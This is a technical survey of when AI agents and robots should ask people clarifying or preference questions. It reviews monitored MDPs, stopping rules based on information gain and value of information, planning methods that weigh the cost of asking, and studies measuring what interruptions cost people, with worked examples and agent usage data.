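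An agent can't always get an answer when it wants one. In a monitored MDP, whether the agent sees its reward depends on conditions such as whether a supervisor is present. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which pressing a button turns monitoring on but incurs a penalty. The best policy leaves monitoring off and goes straight to the goal, because the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it.

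In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) consider rewards that the agent can never see, for example because no supervisor works in the evening. Their agent repeatedly tries to observe each reward. If it still hasn't seen one after enough attempts, it assumes the reward is as low as possible and avoids the action. The researchers prove that the number of steps this takes is polynomial in the size of the problem. The resulting policy is the best one for the worst case, but it may avoid the option the person would have liked most.

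### Asking only when the plan depends on the answer

Another approach is to minimize the number of questions directly. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., AAAI 2026) considers goals that people leave unstated because they assume any plan would achieve them. For example, a tourist asks for a route to the art museum, expecting to cross the river and pass through the city center on the way, but the agent knows about the metro, which avoids both.

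Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal goes through it. The agent considers a set of models of the city that the person might have, finds the bottlenecks in each, and treats them all as possible unstated wishes. If one plan can satisfy all of them, the agent asks nothing. Otherwise it asks about them one at a time, and stops once it has a plan that covers every remaining possibility or knows that no plan can satisfy the person. It chooses each question using an MDP whose states record which wishes the person has confirmed or ruled out.

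For example, suppose a tourist wants to pass the port, the cathedral and the old bridge with a probability of 0.5 each. The port is closed, and there is time for only one of the other two. If the agent asks about the port first, it can stop half the time, because no plan will work if the tourist wants to pass the port. Otherwise, it asks about the cathedral, and then about the bridge only if the tourist wants to pass the cathedral. This takes 1.75 questions on average, compared with 3 for asking about everything and 2.25 for starting with the cathedral.

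Solving this MDP minimizes the expected number of questions if the person always answers correctly. To save computation, Tulli and colleagues add a theorem that it is always best to ask first about wishes that no plan can satisfy, such as the port. They only sketch the proof, and the rule appears to fail for some probabilities. If the tourist wants the cathedral and the bridge with a probability of 0.9 each, and the port with a probability of 0.1, starting with the port takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the cathedral and then the bridge takes 2.09, because the tourist usually wants both and no plan satisfies both, so there is no need to ask about the port.

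In a simulated maze with 64 states, the method asked 3.2 questions on average, while asking about every bottleneck took 11.6. In a layout of four rooms, both approaches needed 3.2. The preparation took about five minutes in each case.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single question and one that asked about everything, and 68.5% would rather buy the first. The preference was clear for a tour guide, where the second robot asked 22 questions, but not statistically significant for an office assistant, where it asked five. Participants' answers matched the best way to do the task only 68.1% of the time, so the assumption that people always answer correctly may be too strong.

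Weng and Zanuttini introduced interactive value iteration in 2013. In this method, the agent asks questions while it is still planning. Ordinary value iteration solves an MDP by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the states that can follow it. The interactive version starts with the order of the possible rewards but not their sizes. It describes each option by how many of each reward it is expected to bring, and the agent asks a question only when the information it already has isn't enough to rank two options.

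Suppose a poor report is worth 0, a good one is worth 1, and the value of a fair one is unknown. The agent might ask whether one good and one poor report are together worth at least as much as two fair ones. If the person says no, a fair report is worth more than half a good one. The agent then knows without asking that three fair reports are better than one good and two poor ones.

Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions is polynomial in the size of the MDP, but it can still be large. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* proposes three changes. The agent lists all its options before asking, since it doesn't need to compare two of them if a third is better than both. It then asks the questions likely to settle the most first. Finally, it tolerates small errors in early rounds of the calculation because later rounds correct them. The paper tests these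 changes on allocating computer servers and on prompting a person with dementia through a daily task such as hand washing.

| Version | Questions, servers | Questions, daily task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.7 | 169.9 |
| List all options first | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Also put the most useful questions first | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| Also tolerate small early errors | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Delay has no downside here because the agent is only calculating and has no work to redo. But few people would answer 66 questions before an assistant did anything, and the simulated person in these tests never made a mistake.

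### Users with unusual preferences

There can be large differences between users even when the average number of questions is low. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) consider a language model that must settle n details of a piece of content, such as a travel plan or an image. Users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, and each user differs from their group on any given detail with probability p. The system asks about k details and guesses the rest. If B of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is n − k − B, so each question reduces utility by as much as a wrong guess.

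Suppose there are five details, 90% of users belong to the majority, and every user's preferences match their group's. If the system asks nothing, majority users get 5 and minority users get 0, an average of 4.5. One question would reveal the user's group and give everyone 4. A system that maximizes the average therefore never asks, which leaves one user in ten with none of the details they wanted.

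Park and colleagues then vary how much the designer cares about inequality. With mild aversion to inequality, asking more questions can be better. With extreme aversion and any noise, the best number falls back to zero, because there can always be a user for whom every guess is wrong, and that user's utility is zero however many questions the system asks. This odd result depends on how much a question counts against utility. In a test with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, a question counted as only 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average utility, while nine were best with strong aversion to inequality and all ten with even stronger aversion.

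The model fixes the same number of questions in advance for every user, which is part of the problem, because the value of a second question depends on the first answer. Suppose a task has 30 details, 90% of users belong to the majority group, and each user has a 10% chance of departing from their group on each detail. A second question can't change the system's guesses if the first answer is typical. But if the first answer is unusual, the user is equally likely to belong to either group, and the benefit of a second question far outweighs the burden of asking it.

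| Policy | Majority users | Minority users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 27.0 | 3.0 | 24.6 |
| Two questions for everyone | 25.0 | 20.9 | 24.6 |
| A second question only after an unusual first answer | 25.8 | 21.0 | 25.3 |

The policy that adapts to the first answer does better on average than asking nothing, with only 1.18 questions per user. Minority users get about seven times as much as they would without questions, and majority users lose little. No fixed number of questions does better on average than asking nothing, so a designer who compared only fixed numbers would conclude that the system shouldn't ask at all.

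An adaptive policy does put more of the burden on people with unusual preferences, who answer 1.9 questions on average in this example, compared with 1.1 for the majority. The calculation also assumes that a question burdens everyone equally, but as Park and colleagues acknowledge, the burden varies with a user's circumstances and with how specific the question is.

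## Stopping rules and query thresholds tested in simulation and with robots

Working systems usually find the best question currently available, estimate the value of its answer, and ask only if that value exceeds a threshold. Their designers rarely compute an optimal policy or rely on worst-case bounds. Researchers have tested several such rules on robots. People struggle to describe numerically how a robot should move, but they can often say which of two movements they prefer.

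### Stopping when a question costs more than it tells

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) consider a household robot that has to learn how its user wants it to pick up plates. The robot describes each movement by a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and models the user's reward as a weighted sum of these features. It shows the user two movements, asks which is better, and updates its belief about the weights, ω.

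Volume removal, a popular earlier method, favors questions whose answers the robot can't predict. If the robot knows only that the best speed is between 0 and 10 meters per second, it may ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which look the same to a person. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice is an optimal question under volume removal, because the robot can't predict which copy the user will pick.

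They choose questions by information gain instead:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_ω[H(q | ω, Q)]

Q is the question, q is the answer, and H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the user's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the possible weights. For two identical movements, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half of all possible users would firmly choose one movement and half the other, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is close to zero, so the gain is almost 1 bit. The formula therefore favors questions that people can answer confidently, even though it has no separate term for difficulty.

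To decide when to stop, the robot subtracts a cost c(Q) from the information gain of each question. It stops when even the best question has a negative balance:

max over Q of [I(ω; q | Q) − c(Q)] < 0

Bıyık and colleagues prove that the best time for the robot to stop asking is when every question's cost exceeds the information it would gain. Because answers partly repeat each other, a series of questions can't gain more information than the sum of what each would gain if asked now. So if every question would cost more than it gains now, any series of questions would also cost more than it gains.

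But the proof assumes a list of questions fixed in advance. If the robot can choose its next question after hearing an answer, the rule may stop too early. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a person wants a table or a chart, and in which of two styles, with all four combinations equally likely. It can ask about the format, about table styles or about chart styles. People answer the format question correctly 90% of the time. They know which style they want for their own format, but answer at random about styles for the other. The format question gains 0.53 bits, and each style question gains 0.5 bits. If each question costs 0.6 bits, the rule stops at once. But after the answer "table", the question about table styles gains 0.9 bits. The two questions together gain 1.43 bits at a cost of 1.2, so the agent should have asked them.

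Like other methods that use information gain, the rule can also keep a robot asking about details that won't affect what it does, and it requires the designer to express a user's time and patience in bits.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, including a car on a highway and a robot that throws objects into baskets. The simulated users chose the first of two movements with probability

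P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two movements. A user picks the better movement 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. With information gain, users gave between 2.8 and 3.5 wrong answers per run on average, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. The robot also learned the weights faster. These users made mistakes exactly where the robot's own formula predicted, however, which gives the method an advantage it might not have with people.

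The evidence from people is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Fifteen participants answered questions about the car and the throwing robot, and 12 about a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulated tasks they significantly preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions.

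Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule only on simulated users, since every human participant answered a fixed number of questions. They gave questions a lower cost when the two movements differed mainly in one feature. Using 100 simulated users, they adjusted the overall cost level so that the balance between information and cost reached zero about when learning leveled off. They then applied the rule to 100 other simulated users, and it stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This shows that the rule maximizes the quantity it was designed to maximize, but not that people would want the questions to end there.

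### Demonstrations before questions

A robot can also learn from demonstrations, in which a person guides it through a movement. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) call demonstrations a passive source, because the robot doesn't choose what the person shows it. They call questions an active source and argue that a robot should use passive sources first.

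Their reasoning splits the total information into two parts:

I(ω; demonstrations and answers) = I(ω; demonstrations) + I(ω; answers | demonstrations)

The first part is the same no matter when the demonstrations arrive. The second part can be larger if the robot has already seen the demonstrations, because it can then ask about what they didn't settle. Similarly, the report agent should read last quarter's report before it asks anything.

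This argument is sound for a single question but isn't a full proof for a longer series, because the robot picks its questions one at a time, and the best next question isn't always part of the best series. The 2019 paper claimed that picking questions this way comes provably close to the most informative series. The 2021 paper withdraws that claim and says that information gain offers no such guarantee when each question depends on earlier answers. The argument is also only about information, so it doesn't cover cases in which searching the passive source takes a long time or work that depends on the answer has already begun.

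In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues compared a robot that received one demonstration before 15 questions with one that received the same demonstration afterwards. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but only slightly. Having a demonstration at all mattered far more. After one demonstration and ten questions, a robot had learned as much about the weights as it did without a demonstration after 30 questions in the driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task, and 20 with the robot arm. More demonstrations didn't always help. With the arm, which is hard to steer well, three gave worse results than one.

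Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways: with five demonstrations, and with one demonstration and 15 questions. They significantly preferred the second way and thought it produced a better robot, but they didn't find it significantly easier. Several complained about the wait, because the robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for all 15. This delay is part of the elicitation cost, but a cost function that covers only the effort of answering would leave it out.

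### Asking in the middle of a drive

The robots described so far ask all their questions before they start work. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) lets a robot ask while it is acting. During training, the robot learns Q(s, a; ω), which is how good action a is in situation s for task ω, across many possible tasks. With a real user, ω is unknown, and at every step the robot can ask the user to choose between two possible next actions.

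The value of asking about actions a₁ and a₂ is

EVOI(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(answer) · max over a of E[Q(s, a; ω) | answer] − max over a of E[Q(s, a; ω)]

This is the VOI from the quarterly report example, applied to the next action. The formula above follows the paper's description in words. The formula printed in the paper puts the maximum inside the average, as if the robot always knew the task when it chose an action. That version always equals zero, because a robot that already knows the task gains nothing from an answer.

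Myers and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slower one, with no room to move further left. An aggressive driver might want to overtake on the right, while a calmer one would rather slow down. Suppose the car believes with a probability of 0.6 that its user is calm, and that the action a user prefers is worth 10 and the other is worth 4. One step then goes as follows:

1. The car works out the value of acting now. Slowing down is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and overtaking is worth 6.4.
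2. It predicts the answers. If users choose their preferred action 90% of the time, the car will hear "slow down" with a probability of 0.58.
3. It updates its belief for each possible answer. After "slow down", the probability that the user is calm rises to 0.93. After "overtake", it falls to 0.14.
4. It finds the best action in each case and averages the values, which gives 9.4. The question is therefore worth 1.8.
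5. It compares this with a threshold. If the threshold is 1, the car asks. If no pair of actions reaches the threshold, it takes the best action without asking.

After either answer, asking the question again is worth less than 0.3, because a second answer is unlikely to change what the car does. The threshold therefore prevents pointless repeat questions without a separate rule.

The method is myopic. It also makes the opposite error by assuming, like Fern and colleagues' shortcut, that the robot will know the task from the next step on. Myers and colleagues suggest that the two errors may partly cancel out, but leave the analysis to future work.

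They compared the method with one that asked at random and one that asked whenever the robot was very uncertain about the value of its best action. They varied the thresholds and plotted the score against the number of questions. For similar numbers of questions, their method scored higher than both alternatives in simulated driving and in a task where a robot arm pushed a block to a place known only to the simulated user.

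In a study with 22 people, each participant answered a simulated car's questions over five drives with each method.

| Average result | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated in consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Asked at important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

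The uncertainty method did badly largely because about four fifths of its questions repeated the one before. A simple ban on repetition might have removed much of the difference. The random method is also a useful comparison because it rarely repeated itself and asked only slightly more questions than the new method. The new method kept much closer to people's preferred speed, and participants rated it significantly higher than the random one on all five survey questions. They rated it significantly higher than the uncertainty method only on the question about important decision points. The methods' lane results were too close to tell apart, given how much they varied between participants.

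The study offers some evidence from real people that timing questions by their value is better than asking them at random times. It can't show how often a car should ask, because Myers and colleagues chose the threshold to produce roughly the number of questions they wanted. The method also assumes that people answer instantly, which is unrealistic on a highway. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting, several steps ahead, when a question will become valuable, so that the user has more time to respond.

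### One answer for several tasks

A question may be worth asking if its answer will help with ten tasks, even if it wouldn't be for one. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, by Vats, Zhao and colleagues, presents COIL, a planner for a robot that faces a known sequence of tasks, such as sorting objects from a conveyor belt into bins. For each object, the robot can act alone or ask the person to teach it a skill, say which grasp or bin they prefer, or do the task themselves.

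In most of the tests, a task costs 10 if the robot does it and 80 if the person does. A preference request costs 20, and a lesson costs 50, 100 or 200, depending on how hard the person finds teaching. Dropping an object or putting it in the wrong place costs 100.

Suppose a lesson costs 100 and the belt will bring five mugs and one vase. If the robot learns to handle mugs, the total cost is 170, with 100 for the lesson, 20 for the preference request and 50 for the robot's work. If the person handled all the mugs, it would cost 400. For the single vase, learning would cost 130, so the robot should hand it to the person, which costs 80. The robot also doesn't need to ask where the vase goes, because the person will place it. At these costs, learning is worthwhile if the belt will bring at least two objects of a kind, or at least four if a lesson costs 200.

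With many kinds of objects and skills that partly carry over from one to another, the number of possible plans becomes very large. Vats and colleagues turn the choice into a standard problem from operations research called facility location. In that problem, a company chooses which warehouses to open so that the total cost of opening them and serving every customer from the cheapest open one is as low as possible:

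min over sets F of [Σ f_i + Σ min over i in F of c_ij]

Here F is the set of open warehouses, f_i is the cost of opening warehouse i, and c_ij is the cost of serving customer j from it. In COIL, tasks are the customers. A lesson is a warehouse that can serve the current task and similar later ones, while the person's help is a warehouse that can serve only one task. Skills the robot already has are warehouses that cost nothing to open. There are fast algorithms for this problem that limit how far the result can be from the best plan. The one Vats and colleagues used was close to optimal in practice.

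To decide whether to ask about a preference, COIL computes the cost of the best plan under its current belief. It then replans for each possible answer and averages the costs, weighted by the probability of each answer. The robot asks if this average plus the cost of asking is no higher than the cost of the current plan. It considers only one request at a time, but it counts the answer's value for all remaining tasks. It replans after each action.

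Vats and colleagues compared COIL with a similar planner that asked about a preference whenever its confidence was too low, and with one that chose requests by information gain. In one simulation, a robot arm packed 30 objects of seven kinds. One kind was a mug too wide for the gripper, so every attempt to teach the robot to pack it failed.

| Cost of a lesson | COIL | Confidence threshold | Information gain | COIL's saving over the better of the two |
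|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,519 | 1,705 | 2,403 | 11% |
| 100 | 1,722 | 1,990 | 3,839 | 13% |
| 200 | 2,099 | 2,644 | 2,528 | 17% |

Vats and colleagues report that the better alternative cost 12% to 20% more than COIL. Part of COIL's advantage came from giving up on the mug. A version that didn't learn from failed lessons cost 7% to 19% more than the full version. The savings were smaller in a simpler grid world where every lesson worked. All the methods tied when a lesson cost 50. COIL saved 6% when a lesson cost 100 and 3% when it cost 200, although the 3% saving wasn't statistically significant.

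A real robot arm then sorted 20 objects in each of five runs. In the four runs without a failed lesson, COIL's average cost was 870, 19% less than the confidence-based planner's 1,075. COIL averaged 1.5 preference requests per run, and the other planner made 14. At 20 each, the extra requests added 250, more than the 205 difference in total cost, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the cost Vats and colleagues assigned to a preference request. In the fifth run, the robot failed to learn how to handle a shiny white mug. COIL handed the remaining mugs to the person and finished with a cost of 1,280, while the other planner kept asking for lessons and finished with 2,320.

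These costs are counts of requests multiplied by assumed costs per request. Nobody timed the teachers or asked how tired they were, and a trained model provided the demonstrations on the conveyor. The results do show that a planner can save requests by first working out who will do each task. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that the planner must know which tasks are coming and that the person's preferences must stay the same. An office assistant that can't foresee next month's requests would have to guess how often it will reuse an answer.

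### Learning whether the answers are any good

All of these rules need an estimate of how reliable the person's answers are. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) treat this reliability as another hidden variable in a POMDP. Their agent has an ask action that returns a suggestion for what to do next. The suggester shares the agent's goal, so the agent asks for advice rather than preferences, but it must still decide when an unreliable answer is worth asking for.

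The suggester recommends action σ in state s with probability proportional to exp(λ · Q(s, σ)), where Q is the value of the action and λ is the suggester's reliability. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 0 picks at random. One with λ = 1 recommends the best action 67% of the time, and one with λ = 5 almost always does. The agent keeps a joint belief about the state of the world and about whether λ is 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. A suggestion that fits what the agent has observed raises its estimate of λ, and a bad one lowers it.

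Asmar and Kochenderfer first solve the problem without the ask action to get the values Q. They then add the action and compute a policy with a standard approximate POMDP solver. Unlike the myopic rules, this policy can take later questions into account. One test was a pursuit game in which the agent had to catch a moving target. Asking carried no separate penalty, but the target kept moving while the agent asked. An agent that never asked earned −10.77 per round on average.

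| Suggester's reliability (λ) | Agent that assumes λ = 5: questions | Reward | Agent that learns λ: questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | −15.01 | 0.3 | −11.28 |
| 1 | 9.2 | −11.74 | 5.3 | −11.01 |
| 2 | 5.7 | −9.41 | 4.5 | −9.13 |
| 5 | 3.5 | −7.34 | 3.2 | −7.36 |

The agent that assumed the advice was good asked most often when the advice was worthless, because bad suggestions left it uncertain. The agent that learned λ avoided most of this harm and lost almost no performance when the advice was good. With a mediocre suggester, however, it still asked about five questions per round and did slightly worse than if it had never asked.

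In a second test, a rover collecting rock samples lost 1 point of reward for each suggestion it requested. The agents that learned λ never asked, however good the suggester was. Yet an agent that assumed λ = 5 earned a reward of 11.8 with the best suggester, compared with 10.2 for one that never asked. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider not asking rational, given the agents' initial beliefs. But an agent that never asks can't learn that the advice is good. If it will work with the same person for a long time, a few trial questions could increase its total reward despite the penalty for asking.

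The suggesters in these tests were all simulated, and most followed the same formula the agent used to interpret them. One exception gave only a rough direction, and only when the target was near certain walls. The agents still did much better with its help, scoring about −7.4 while asking three to four questions per round. This is mild evidence that the agent's model of the answers doesn't have to be exact, though a program with a fixed rule is far more predictable than a person.

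Asmar and Kochenderfer also let the suggester's reliability change over time, for example to represent a tired operator. An agent that expected such changes recovered faster when the advice got worse. But it also kept checking a suggester who was always useless, asking 5.8 questions per round instead of 0.3. They warn that too many requests can burden people and make later suggestions worse. In their model, though, reliability changes at random, regardless of how often the agent asks, so the agent can't learn to ask less to keep the suggestions good.

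## What interruptions cost people

Every calculation so far has used an assumed cost for a question. Researchers in human-computer interaction have measured parts of this cost, mostly long before language-model agents existed. In two of these experiments, from 2004 and 2008, interruptions hurt people's mood but did not measurably hurt their work. Gulati and colleagues cite both as evidence that the timing of an interruption affects how a task turns out and that people take time to recover from badly timed interruptions, though neither experiment found this.

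### Good and bad moments

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, first predicted the best and worst moments to interrupt someone using a computer. They showed 25 people videos of someone doing computer tasks and asked them to note where one broad step ended and the next began, then to do the same for smaller steps. Agreement between viewers ranged from 60% to 80%. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best time to interrupt would be between two steps that most viewers recognized, and the worst would be partway through a small step. When someone is correcting a document, for example, the best moment would be just after they finish a correction and the worst would be while they are typing one.

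Sixteen students then did 12 short tasks each. They corrected film reviews, summarized news clips, and searched professors' web pages for a publication. In three quarters of the tasks, a window filled the screen at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment, or a random one. It showed the first paragraph of a news story, and the student had to pick a suitable title at once. After each task, the students rated their experience on scales from 0 to 5.

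| Rating | Random moment compared with best | Worst moment compared with best |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 43% higher | 56% higher |
| Frustration | 20% higher | 49% higher |
| Time pressure | 37% higher | 55% higher |

Students also thought the program showed 43% more respect for their task at the best moment than at the worst. The paper's introduction describes the 56% as a reduction from worst to best. That would be a much larger effect, since a 56% rise from best to worst equals a 36% reduction from worst to best.

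The timing of the pop-up had no significant effect on how quickly students returned to their tasks or on how long the tasks took, excluding time spent on the pop-up. The log recorded only whole seconds, so it could have missed short delays.

The best and worst moments differed by a statistically significant amount on all three ratings in the table and on respect. The best moment differed significantly from a random one only on time pressure. The study had 16 participants, so it is decent evidence that some moments are worse than others, but weak evidence that a system gains much by finding the best one. A pop-up that appeared during the news clip covered it, and many students turned the sound down until they had dealt with the pop-up. A small notification in the corner of the screen would have avoided that problem whenever it appeared.

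### Why breaks are cheaper

The usual explanation is that people in the middle of a step are holding a lot in mind. Bailey and Konstan (2006) say that between two tasks, people have released the mental resources they needed for the first and haven't yet committed them to the second. Adamczyk and Bailey add that the next step is easy to remember if it is a familiar unit of work. Someone who has just finished a paragraph only needs to remember to write the next one, but someone who stops halfway through a sentence may lose the rest of it.

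Every step in a task contains smaller steps, so there are many possible breaks, some better than others. Adamczyk and Bailey used the breaks that most viewers noticed. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, identified large and small breaks using hierarchical task analysis, which divides a task into goals and subgoals. She describes earlier research as mixed, with interruptions harmful or beneficial depending on which of their features an experiment varies.

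### Faster work, more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) examined the subject of interruptions rather than their timing. The 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager with a full inbox. Each answered 12 emails without interruptions and 12 in each of two conditions in which a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes. In one condition, the supervisor asked about human resources, such as how many employees were in the department that day. In the other, the supervisor asked about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 people.

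| Average | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People answered emails faster when a supervisor kept interrupting them, with no significant difference in errors or politeness. The measured times exclude the minutes they spent on the supervisor's questions, so the interruptions didn't necessarily shorten the whole session. Shorter emails probably explain part of the gain, but email length fell by only 7% and 4% in the two interrupted conditions, while time fell by 11% and 10%.

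Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that the faster pace causes the stress. Each interruption may also slow people down briefly, with the faster pace hiding the delay. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's speed immediately after an interruption. People often cite this paper for the claim that it takes 23 minutes to get back to a task, but that figure doesn't appear in it.

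Interruptions raised stress by about a third, and questions on the same topic as the task were no less stressful than unrelated ones, although people in an earlier field study had said that interruptions about their current work were helpful. An agent therefore can't assume that a relevant question will cause little stress. But the supervisor's questions about human resources didn't help anyone answer the emails, whereas answering a good preference query improves the work the person receives.

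Each condition lasted only about 20 minutes, and Mark and colleagues say they can't tell whether people would get used to the interruptions or become more stressed. People who were more open to new experiences or had a greater need for structure finished interrupted work faster, though the two traits together explained only 14% of the variation in how long the work took.

These findings complicate the models. If a designer measured elicitation cost only in lost working time, both experiments would support counting little more than the time it takes to answer. The other measured effects are annoyance and stress, which are much harder to weigh against the quality of a report.

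### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows how a system could take the person's state into account when deciding whether to ask. When someone opened an email in Microsoft Outlook, Horvitz's program LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule an appointment or look at their calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the person, or open the calendar and fill in the details itself. Each option has one utility if the person wants the service and another if they don't, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility.

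Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| | Person wants an appointment | Person doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Acting is then worth 0.2 + 0.8p, asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p. Asking is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and acting is better than asking if p is above 0.75. LookOut should therefore ask only when p is between these values.

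If the person is busy and a question is worth only 0.7, the thresholds move to 0.375 and 0.625. In some cases where LookOut would have asked, it now does nothing, and in others it acts without asking. If the value of asking falls below 0.6, LookOut should never ask, but should act whenever p is above 0.5 and otherwise do nothing. So a system guesses more when interruptions are very disruptive, which is safe only if its wrong guesses do little harm.

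Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task. If the action's utility in the example falls from 0.2 to 0 while a question has a utility of 0.7, the probability threshold for acting rises from 0.625 to 0.7. But when a person is in a hurry, failing to provide a service they want does more harm, so the system should step in at a lower probability.

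LookOut had default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Setting thresholds is easier than putting a number on annoyance, though any pair of thresholds still implies an assumption about it. Horvitz didn't measure the utilities or test whether the thresholds suited people.

LookOut, a scheduling program, recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened its scheduling service. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point where the time leveled off. The program used this pattern to delay its offer of help until the person had probably finished reading. If it asked a question and got no reply, it waited, longer if the person seemed to want help, and then withdrew with an apologetic gesture.

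### The person's moment and the agent's

LookOut's questions were about the email the person was already reading, so the program usually needed an answer when it was convenient for the person to give one. But an agent that prepares a report in the background may need an answer while the person is halfway through a sentence in another document.

Suppose a question costs 1 at a break and 1.5 at other times, and the person's next break is two steps of the agent's work away. If each idle step costs 0.5, as in the ten-step task, sitting idle until the break costs 1 and saves 0.5, so the agent should ask now. If it instead continues with its best guess, which has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, and redoing a step costs 1, the two steps add 0.6 in expected rework, still more than the saving. But if the break is only one step away, the expected rework is 0.3, and the agent should continue with its guess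 and ask at the break. It should also wait for a break two steps away if it has two steps of work that don't depend on the answer.

The agent would also have to know when the break was coming. Adamczyk and Bailey's experimenter watched each student's screen and sent the pop-up by hand, and LookOut could detect which message was open. An agent running on a company server usually can't see what the person is doing. It may do better to leave its question where the person can read it when they choose, and to send immediate notifications only in urgent cases.

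### Records of use

Data from deployed agents show how often people and agents stop each other, but not what each stop costs. Across 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often as tasks got harder, but their interruptions increased more slowly than its questions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

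People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user. Experienced users also rely more on automatic approval, so people seem to move from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in as they gain experience. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

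In 32% of these interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or made a correction, and a well-timed question might have prevented some of them. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 5%, people changed their requirements partway through, which an earlier question probably wouldn't have revealed. Among Anthropic's employees, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

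The length of a turn affects what a question interrupts. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so the person was probably still looking at the screen when it ended. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for someone to become absorbed in other work. The laboratory results are more relevant to these long turns.

Other data suggest that long, unattended work is becoming more common. Drew Johnston and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, they sampled 0.1% to 4% of active users between January and June 2026, including personal accounts, organizations and OpenAI's own staff. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who assigned at least one task that would take an experienced person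 over eight hours rose almost tenfold during the period. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June the heaviest 1% of the company's own daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work per day. Sixty hours is equivalent to six agents running continuously through a ten-hour working day.

These figures measure how much work people delegate, not how many questions they get back. A model estimated the task lengths (Virtualization Review, 2026), and the estimates cover only individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their queries. The Next Web notes that all the study's statistics come from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting Codex. Anthropic's study has similar limits. It covers one company's products, Claude itself classified the sessions, and most of the work was software engineering.

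Wang and colleagues cite an internal study at Anthropic by Nathan Wilmers and colleagues (2026), which describes employees managing competing requests from agents and building tools to decide which to deal with first. If people build software to sort the requests, the burden is probably noticeable, but this evidence doesn't quantify it.

### Questions about delegated work

Both laboratory experiments interrupted people's own work with requests that didn't help with that work and that they had to answer immediately. An agent's question is about a task the person delegated and wants done, and it can often wait for an answer, so it may be less annoying than a quiz about a news story.

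An agent's question can also be more demanding than the supervisor's questions in Mark and colleagues' experiment, which were self-contained and didn't require people to reconstruct a second task. A person who delegated a report in the morning and gets a question about it in the afternoon has to leave their current work, remember what they asked for, and perhaps read what the agent has done so far. Then they have to return to what they were doing.

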